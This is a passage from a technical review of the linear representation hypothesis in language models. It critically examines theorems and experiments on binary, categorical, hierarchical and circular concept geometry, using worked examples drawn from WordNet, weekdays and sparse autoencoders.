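Liu and colleagues instead consider contexts that almost determine every concept. They show that the KL divergence between the posterior and a product of separate posteriors then goes to zero. But the logarithms of the probabilities can still differ a lot. Suppose a context gives probability 0.99 to a royal woman, 0.004 to a royal man, 0.004 to a non-royal woman and 0.002 to a non-royal man. The KL divergence from the product is only 0.007, but the product gives the non-royal man a probability of 0.000036 instead of 0.002, so the logarithm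 is off by 4. The embedding formula uses logarithms, so errors in the probabilities of unlikely lists can matter a lot.

### When the approximation holds

Liu and colleagues claim that the error disappears if the context and the next token together reveal every concept (ε = 0). Their argument works if the token alone reveals every concept, which is the injectivity assumption of Jiang and colleagues. Otherwise, p(c|y) gives positive weight to some lists that the context rules out. For those lists, ln p(c|x, y) is minus infinity, so h is infinite rather than zero.

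For small positive ε, they bound the error in the log-odds by roughly

2T|ln ε| + δ.

T is the total variation distance between p(c|y) and p(c|y0), which is 0 if each list has the same probability given either token and 1 if no list can produce both tokens. The number δ limits how much ln p(c|x, y) and ln p(c|x, y0) can differ for any list. The theorem requires δ to go to zero, and T to go to zero faster than 1/|ln ε|.

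The condition on δ is much more restrictive than it appears. By Bayes' rule, the difference it bounds equals ln [p(y|c)/p(y0|c)] minus the log-odds of y against y0 in context x. Only the second term depends on x, so if the bound holds for every list and context, those log-odds can vary by at most 2δ between contexts. As δ approaches 0, the relative probabilities of the chosen tokens become independent of the context.

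For example, suppose gender is the only concept, both genders are equally common, and the next token is a feminine or masculine word that matches the gender with probability m. The formula predicts log-odds of (2m − 1)s(x) for the feminine word.

| Probability of female given x | m = 1: true and predicted | m = 0.9: true | m = 0.9: predicted | m = 0.51: true | m = 0.51: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
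| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.52 | 1.76 | 0.032 | 0.044 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.11 | 3.68 | 0.039 | 0.092 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 2.19 | 5.53 | 0.040 | 0.138 |

If words always match the gender, the formula is exact, although T has its largest possible value. With m = 0.9, the true log-odds cannexceed ln 9, or 2.20, but the prediction grows without limit as the context becomes more certain. With m = 0.51, T is only 0.02 and the error looks small, but in the last row the prediction is more than three times the true value. The formula is accurate when words are more reliable than contexts. For example, with m = 0.999 and a context that makes female 99% likely, the true value is 4.50 and the prediction is 4.59.

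Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the condition on T is hard to verify, but they estimate the error bound for the 27 concepts of Park and colleagues. They trained a probe for each concept, rescaled the 27 probabilities to add up to 1, and treated the result as a posterior. Excluding the reference concept, the estimates of T ranged from 0.08 to 0.29, and T|ln ε| ranged from 0.02 to 0.09. They consider these values small, but the product is small mainly because their estimate of ε is 0.75, which makes |ln ε| only 0.29. With ε = 0.001, the largest product would be 2.03. The rescaling also treats the concepts as mutually exclusive, so ε would be 0.9 or more if ten of them were certainly present. These estimates provide little support for the theorem's assumptions.

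### Simulations and language models

In the simulations, Liu and colleagues generated binary concepts from random graphs and scrambled them into observed binary variables. They trained a small network to predict one hidden variable from the rest, then fitted logistic regression to predict the concepts from the network's features. With three concepts, accuracy rose as the network received more of the 24 possible observed variables. Linear readout also worked for four to eight concepts and for graphs with different numbers of edges. However, more observed variables provide more information about the concepts, so accuracy could rise even if the features were not linear in the log-posteriors.

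For language models, Liu and colleagues computed two vectors for each of the 27 concepts. One was the average difference between the words in the concept's pairs, and the other was the weights of a probe trained to tell those words apart. They scaled both to length one and took the dot product of every difference with every probe. In models from the LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3, Pythia and DeepSeek-R1 families, the resulting table was close to an identity matrix, meaning that each probe aligned with its own concept and much less with the others. To check that the alignment did not come from using the same words for both vectors, they computed the differences from half of the word pairs and trained the probes on the other half. They also compared the results with probes trained on shuffled labels, and concluded that the alignment was real.

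The experiment supports the claim that these concepts have directions, but it hardly tests the log-posterior formula. A probe that separates two groups of vectors normally has a positive dot product with the difference between their averages, and unrelated directions are often nearly orthogonal in thousands of dimensions.

### Concepts as affine subspaces

In *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) use continuous variables and ask which data would reveal a concept. Each observation comes from a hidden vector z through an unknown map, which can be highly non-linear but must be differentiable and send different vectors to different observations. A simple concept is a vector a, and its value is the dot product a·z. The hidden vectors with value b form the affine subspace a·z = b, which in three dimensions is a plane that need not pass through the origin.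 If a measures how red an object is, each plane contains the hidden vectors of images with the same degree of redness. Concepts made up of several simple ones satisfy several such equations at once.

The data consist of a base dataset and further datasets selected for particular concept values. Selection is noisy: it keeps each observation with a weight proportional to exp(−(a·z − b)²/2σ²). The logarithm of a selected dataset's density relative to the base is therefore

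−(a·z)²/2σ² + b(a·z)/σ² + a constant.

If two datasets are selected for the values b1 and b2 of a single concept, subtracting their log-ratios cancels the (a·z)² terms and leaves (b1 − b2)(a·z)/σ² plus a constant. The datasets alone determine this difference, so every model that fits them must agree on a·z up to scale and shift.

For n simple concepts, Rajendran and colleagues prove that n + 2 datasets, including the base dataset, are typically enough. The concepts' vectors must be linearly independent, and for any two concepts, some dataset must select for the first without the second. The learner does not need to know which concepts each dataset selects for. It recovers the concepts' values up to order, scale and shift. Five concepts need about seven datasets even if z has 1,000 dimensions, whereas methods that recover all of z would need about 1,000. In simulations with non-linear maps,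 the correlation between recovered and true values was 0.96 for two concepts in three dimensions and 0.87 for four concepts in eight.

In their experiment with a language model, they assume that LLaMA-7B has already learned z up to a linear map and that truthfulness is one of its linear concepts. To steer the model towards true answers, they average the differences between its vectors for true and false answers, giving more weight to examples that resemble the current question. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, this raised multiple-choice accuracy from 25.7% to 29.5%, compared with 28.8% for an unweighted average. The weighted average also changed the model's predictions more, with a KL divergence from the original model of 0.41, compared with 0.27 for the unweighted average.

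### What each approach assumes

| | Jiang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Rajendran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | Binary | Any finite number of values | Continuous |
| What reveals them | The next token alone | The context and next token together, almost completely | The observation, through an injective map |
| Linearity | Derived | Derived, approximately | Part of the definition |
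| Gradient descent | Needed for Theorems 4 and 5 | Not needed | Not needed |

Liu and colleagues assume that the model's probabilities are exactly right instead of relying on gradient descent. No finite embedding can satisfy this assumption when a context completely rules out a concept value. The gradient-descent argument was designed for that case, so the two approaches cover different contexts. The log-posterior formula is exact when tokens reveal every concept, but it can fail badly when injectivity is relaxed and they do not.

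### Which direction is which concept

Even an exact linear formula does not identify the concepts. Suppose that f(x) = s1a1 + s2a2, where s1 and s2 are the log-odds of gender and royalty. The same embedding is also

½(s1 + s2)(a1 + a2) + ½(s1 − s2)(a1 − a2).

Without further information, nothing in the embeddings favours a1 and a2 over their sum and difference.

The generative model of Liu and colleagues has a similar ambiguity. We can replace gender with an artificial concept that is 1 for "queen" and "man" and 0 for "king" and "woman". This concept and royalty together still distinguish all four words. Because the model allows any dependence between concepts, it can produce exactly the same text with the artificial concept as with gender. The theorem therefore cannot explain why a model would represent the concepts that people name.

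Labels can resolve the ambiguity. Liu and colleagues use counterfactual word pairs, and Rajendran and colleagues use datasets selected for particular concepts. Both methods require someone to choose the concepts in advance, at least when collecting the data.

Sparse autoencoders are small networks that look for concepts without labels by rewriting each vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned collection. Liu and colleagues trained four kinds on the final layer of Pythia models, with 32,768 features each, and compared the best-matching features with probes for the 27 concepts. For Pythia-2.8B, the average correlations ranged from 0.70 to 0.77. The relation between a thing and its part scored at most 0.51. Pronoun/possessive scored up to 0.995, but it had only four word pairs, so one of the 32,768 features could match well by chance.

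In *Concept Component Analysis*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) accept that the mixture cannot be separated uniquely without further constraints, especially when there are more concepts than dimensions. They therefore assume that only a few concept values are active in any context. Because a log-posterior of 0 means a probability of 1, they apply the sparsity penalty to approximate posteriors instead of to the features. Their best variant reached correlations of about 0.70–0.80 with supervised probes, compared with 0.60–0.70 for sparse autoencoders. With few labelled examples, its advantage across 113 classification datasets was not statistically significant, though it did better on nearly all of the eight datasets used to test unfamiliar kinds of text.

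Sparsity can make the solution unique under some conditions, but they concede that these often fail when data is limited and optimisation is imperfect. Their main penalty also has a theoretical weakness, because the posteriors of a concept's values always add up to 1. With exact posteriors for every value, the penalty would be the same in every context.

Training may favour some decompositions over others. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) describes networks trained to predict sequences generated by several hidden factors. The networks represented uncertainty about each factor in a separate part of the embedding, even when they had enough dimensions to represent all combinations jointly. If gender and royalty behave like separate factors in text, such a preference would favour them over artificial combinations. However, the experiments used artificial sequences with known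 factors, and the factors in natural text are not given in advance.

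## Concepts that are not single straight directions

Most of the derivations so far concern binary concepts at a model's final layer. Many concepts have more than two values, some have values arranged in a cycle, and much of the evidence for linear directions comes from earlier layers.

### Categories and their members

"Dog" has no counterpart that differs from it only in not being an animal, so "animal" has no counterfactual pairs. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines such concepts by steering. The critics of whitening reran the code from this follow-up. The paper uses the coordinates of the causal inner product, in which token and context vectors share one space.

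Adding any positive multiple of the animal vector a to a context embedding must make animal words more likely. It must not affect causally separable concepts or choices within the category, such as mammal against bird. By the log-odds identity, adding a changes the log-odds of "dog" against "eagle" by a·(g("dog") − g("eagle")), which therefore has to be zero. All animal words then have the same dot product with a. By the same argument, so do all other words, at a lower value. Shifting every unembedding by one vector changes no prediction, so we can set the lower value to zero. The gap between the two values also gives a a natural length, such that

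a·g(y) = |a|² for every animal word, and a·g(y) = 0 for every other word.

In an invented example, g is (1, 0, 0) for every mammal, (0, 1, 0) for every bird, (0, 0, 1) for every fish and (0, 0, 0) for "oak". The mammal, bird and fish vectors are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the animal vector is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). Adding three times the animal vector to a context embedding raises the score of every animal by 1 and doesn't change the score of "oak", so the odds of "dog" against "eagle" stay the same.

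The three category vectors form a triangle, and the animal vector points from the origin to its centre. The steps from mammal to bird, (−1, 1, 0), and from animal to mammal, (⅔, −⅓, −⅓), are both perpendicular to the animal vector. Park and colleagues prove that both relations hold whenever one category contains others and all have exact vectors. Differences between member words are perpendicular to the parent's vector because that vector has the same dot product with every member. Extending this to differences between category vectors requires the causal inner product, which matches token directions with steering directions.

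A concept with k values gives a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle to k corners in k − 1 dimensions, if contexts can give those values any combination of probabilities. Suppose each value has one token, and g("trout") − g("dog") were c times g("eagle") − g("dog"). Then the log-odds of "trout" against "dog" would be c times those of "eagle" against "dog" in every context, and contexts could not produce most combinations of probabilities. The k − 1 differences from any one corner must therefore be linearly independent.

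Independence is easy to satisfy in thousands of dimensions, and *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* found that meaningless random categories form simplices too. But independence conflicts with an assumption behind the binary results. If the king/queen and man/woman differences are equal, the four words lie in a plane and form a parallelogram. If they are treated as one concept with four freely adjustable probabilities, they have to form a tetrahedron. A model can satisfy only one of these conditions, and which one depends on whether the log-odds of the two pairs move together.

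### Tests on WordNet

WordNet is a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings. Park and colleagues estimated vectors for more than 900 of its categories, mainly in Gemma-2B, using 70% of each category's words. They chose each direction to separate a category's words from other words while keeping the category's own words close together. The held-out 30% mostly had readings near the predicted value, while random words had readings near zero. When they shuffled the unembeddings among the tokens, the readings for the held-out words also fell to near zero. This is good evidence that many categories have a vector.

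They then added the vector for a contrast between two categories and measured the change in log-odds for word pairs from that contrast and from a contrast lower in the hierarchy.

| Contrast added | Change in its own pairs | Lower contrast | Change in its pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant/animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal/reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid/solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal/food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
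| scientist/contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete/player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The lower contrasts barely change on average, but the theorem predicts no change for any pair. A standard deviation of 1.22 means the odds of a particular mammal against a particular reptile often shift by a factor of three or more.

The evidence for orthogonality is harder to interpret. The cosine between a parent's vector and the step from parent to child was close to zero for most categories. In a control, Park and colleagues replaced the parent with a random category, and the cosine moved far from zero. But this would happen even if the random category's vector r were unrelated to the child's vector v, because (v − r)·r would be about −|r|². If the two vectors had equal length, the cosine would be about −0.71. Lee and colleagues call the contrast between real and random parents largely trivial for the same reason.

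Shuffled unembeddings also gave cosines near zero, because the parent's word list contains the child's. Suppose a child category has one token, with unembedding (1, 0), and its parent adds another, with unembedding (0, 1). The parent's average is (½, ½) and the step from it to the child is (½, −½), and these two vectors are perpendicular whatever the words mean. Park and colleagues therefore drew 70% of the words separately for each category, so that the parent's list no longer contained all of the child's. The shuffled cosines then fell to around −0.2, while the original ones stayed near zero. In a reply to the critics, Park cites this result as evidence that the orthogonality is more than a product of nested lists or high dimension.

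That conclusion is reasonable, but the result adds little to the first test. If mammals that weren't used to estimate the animal vector have about the same projection onto it as the animals that were, the step from the animal vector to the average mammal will be nearly perpendicular to the animal vector.

Park and colleagues also expected mammal and bird to have similar vectors, because both contain the animal vector. In Gemma, categories close together in WordNet did have higher cosines, and shuffling removed the similarity between siblings. But the theorem doesn't imply this similarity. In the invented example, the mammal and bird vectors are perpendicular because their differing parts cancel the effect of the shared animal vector. An exact mammal vector gives "eagle" the same reading as "oak". The measured similarity between siblings therefore suggests that real category vectors are not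 exact, and that birds lie closer to the mammal direction than trees do.

These results extend the binary definitions and contradict the derivations only on the choice between parallelogram and tetrahedron. They do not explain where the vectors come from, because Park and colleagues assume that linear representations exist and study their structure.

### Combining attributes

A category can also be defined by its attributes, such as having feathers and laying eggs. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) gives each attribute a direction and a threshold. An object has the attribute if its vector's reading along that direction exceeds the threshold. The vectors that meet this condition form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. A concept is the intersection of its attributes' half-spaces, so a more specific concept occupies a smaller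 region. This is less demanding than an exact category vector, because members can have different readings as long as they all exceed the threshold.

Any two concepts have a meet, the concept whose objects have all the attributes of both, and a join, the most specific concept that covers both. A collection of concepts with these operations is a lattice. Xiong proves that applying thresholds to linear readings always produces a lattice, but the proof uses the readings only to fill in a table of which objects have which attributes. Any such table gives a lattice, even one filled in at random, so the evidence has to come from whether the table records the objects' attributes correctly.

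Xiong tested this on five parts of WordNet, with attribute labels written by GPT-4o. The score was F1, which combines the share of predicted attributes that are correct with the share of correct attributes found. Linear directions scored between 70% and 83% across three models, and random directions scored 45–50%. Using the readings to predict which concepts include others was harder. LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 77% for animals, but Mistral-7B scored 57% for plants, where a simpler method based on averages scored 61%.

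The evidence for meets and joins is weaker. In the region model, the meet of two concepts requires every attribute that either concept has. But the graded score for a meet takes the smaller of the two readings for each attribute. This keeps only the attributes the concepts share, so it describes a join. The examples also look more like near neighbours than intersections. For "dog" and "wolf", the meet returned "hound", "puppy" and "terrier", none of which is a wolf.

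The lattice hypothesis assumes linear attribute directions, so it is compatible with the derivations, but the derivations do not predict its thresholds. These tests also use hidden states averaged over all the tokens of a name, which are not the vectors that enter the softmax.

### From patterns of similarity to shapes

Co-occurrence statistics offer an explanation of hierarchical geometry that does not start from steering. As Karkada and colleagues showed, word2vec approximately factorises a table of word associations and learns its largest eigenvectors first. Suppose that in this table "dog", "cat", "eagle" and "robin" each have an entry of 1 with themselves, 0.6 with the other word of their class and 0.2 with words of the other class. The eigenvectors are:

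| Pattern over dog, cat, eagle, robin | What it separates | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | nothing within the group | 2.0 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | mammals from birds | 1.2 |
| (1, −1, 0, 0) | dog from cat | 0.4 |
| (0, 0, 1, −1) | eagle from robin | 0.4 |

The broad split has the larger eigenvalue because words in the same class have more similar neighbours. The patterns are perpendicular, so the step from "cat" to "dog" is perpendicular to the mammal/bird axis. This depends on the symmetry of the table. If "cat" appeared near "robin" more often than "dog" did, the eigenvectors would mix the two splits.

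*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) makes this argument for symmetric parts of WordNet. It predicts that successive principal components of word2vec vectors separate broad categories first, then narrower ones, and reports the same pattern in large language models. On this account, the hierarchical geometry exists but does not require concept directions to be exactly orthogonal.

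A cyclic pattern of similarities gives a circle by the same reasoning. Number the days of the week from 0 to 6, and suppose that the entry for two days depends only on how far apart they are around the week: 1 for the same day, 0.7 for neighbours, 0.3 for days two apart and 0.1 for days three apart. Let θ be a seventh of a full turn, about 51 degrees, and give day j the value cos(kθj) for some whole number k. Multiplying the table by this pattern combines each day with the days m steps before and after it, and

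cos(kθ(j + m)) + cos(kθ(j − m)) = 2 cos(kθm) cos(kθj).

The result is the original pattern multiplied by

λk = 1 + 1.4 cos(kθ) + 0.6 cos(2kθ) + 0.2 cos(3kθ).

The pattern is therefore an eigenvector. The sine pattern has the same eigenvalue, so the eigenvectors for k = 1, 2 and 3 come in pairs. The eigenvalue is 3.2 for k = 0, where every day has the same value, and 1.56, 0.27 and 0.07 for k = 1, 2 and 3. Three-dimensional vectors keep the constant pattern and the first pair, which places day j at the angle θj on a circle. Additional dimensions bend the circle out of its plane. If writers use Saturday and Sunday differently from the other days, the table loses its symmetry and the circle is distorted.

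### Days, months and numbers

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels and colleagues, 2025) and *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell and colleagues, 2025) report circles of this kind for weekdays and months. A manifold, the term in the second title, is a smooth curve or surface. Lee and colleagues report these circles in the intermediate layers of GPT-2 small and Mistral-7B.

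A model cannot represent "the next day" as a single direction. The seven steps from Monday to Tuesday, Tuesday to Wednesday and so on lead back to Monday, so they sum to zero, but positive multiples of one nonzero vector cannot sum to zero. The binary theorems do not cover this relation, because each day would have to be the first member of one pair and the second member of another. Theorem 10 of Jiang and colleagues allows a concept to have several dimensions, but its concepts are still binary.

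The softmax is also a reason why the unembeddings of the seven days might not lie on a straight line. If they did, their scores would rise steadily from one end to the other, or all be equal, so a day in the middle could never be the single most likely one. On a circle, a context embedding that points towards a day gives that day the highest score. The log-odds identity still holds for every pair of days, and yes/no questions can still have linear probes. For example, a straight line across the circle separates Saturday and Sunday from the working days.

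Steering has to change, however, because "the next day" corresponds to a rotation, which is a linear map but not a fixed vector to add. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, adding Tuesday's vector minus Monday's to Thursday's vector gives a vector of length 1.76 that points between Wednesday and Thursday, so the day moves back from Thursday instead of forward to Friday.

Finding a circle also doesn't show that the model uses it. Lee and colleagues distinguish whether a feature can be decoded from whether later computation depends on it. An intervention can test for this dependence by replacing Monday's component in the plane of the circle with Thursday's. If the model computes with the circle, its answer to "Which day is two days after Monday?" should change from Wednesday to Saturday.

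Lee and colleagues list spiral representations of numbers, which combine a line with a circle, in the final layers of GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and LLaMA-3-8B during two-digit addition. One would expect a spiral if the similarity between numbers depended on both their size and a repeating feature such as the last digit. The log-odds identity applies in the final layer, but number is a concept with many values. The spiral therefore counts against the general claim that all features are straight directions, but does not contradict the theorems about binary concepts.

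### Before the final layer

Let h be the vector at an earlier layer and F the rest of the network, so that f(x) = F(h) if we hold the other positions in the text fixed. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are then

F(h)·(g("queen") − g("king")).

If F were linear, this would be a linear function of h, and parallel differences at the output would give parallel probe directions at the earlier layer. But F is not linear. For example, a later layer could compute the product of two hidden features that each equal 1 or −1. Whether the two features match would then be a linear concept at the output. In the earlier layer, the four combinations are at the corners of a square, with the matching ones at opposite corners, so no straight line separates the matching combinations from the other two.

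Extending the theorems backwards therefore needs a further argument that the remaining layers treat a concept direction in much the same way in every context. Lee and colleagues list among their critical discussions Muraleedharan's *On the Limits of Linear Representation Hypotheses in Large Language Models* (2025), an analysis based on dynamical systems. A dynamical system is a state that changes step by step according to a rule. Viewing the layers as such steps makes the missing argument more concrete. A transformer layer adds an update U(h) to the vector it receives. Two vectors that differ by v before the layer will differ afterwards by

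v + U(h + v) − U(h).

Differences that are parallel before the layer will not be parallel after it unless the last two terms are small or similar across contexts, and further layers can make them less parallel. This limits where the final-layer results apply but does not contradict them, because they do not cover earlier steps.

Lee and colleagues argue that one can connect the definitions of linearity at layers other than the last. At any layer, steering by adding cv to a vector h changes the reading h·v of a probe along v by c|v|². This doesn't show that the model's output changes, or that training would create such a direction. Garg and colleagues assume linear representation in intermediate layers and leave open when linear probes could work without it.

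The evidence for linear structure in these layers is experimental. Lee and colleagues report that steering and probing for sentiment work best in the middle layers and get worse towards the end. For traits including truthfulness, refusal and sycophancy, layer 15 of a 28-layer model gave the best results. Information about places and dates becomes linearly readable by about halfway through the network. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) extends the study of hierarchies to these layers and to multi-token names, such as "Babe Ruth" as an instance of "baseball player", which have no single unembedding. These findings are compatible with the derivations, but they can't confirm theorems about the final layer and may have a different cause.
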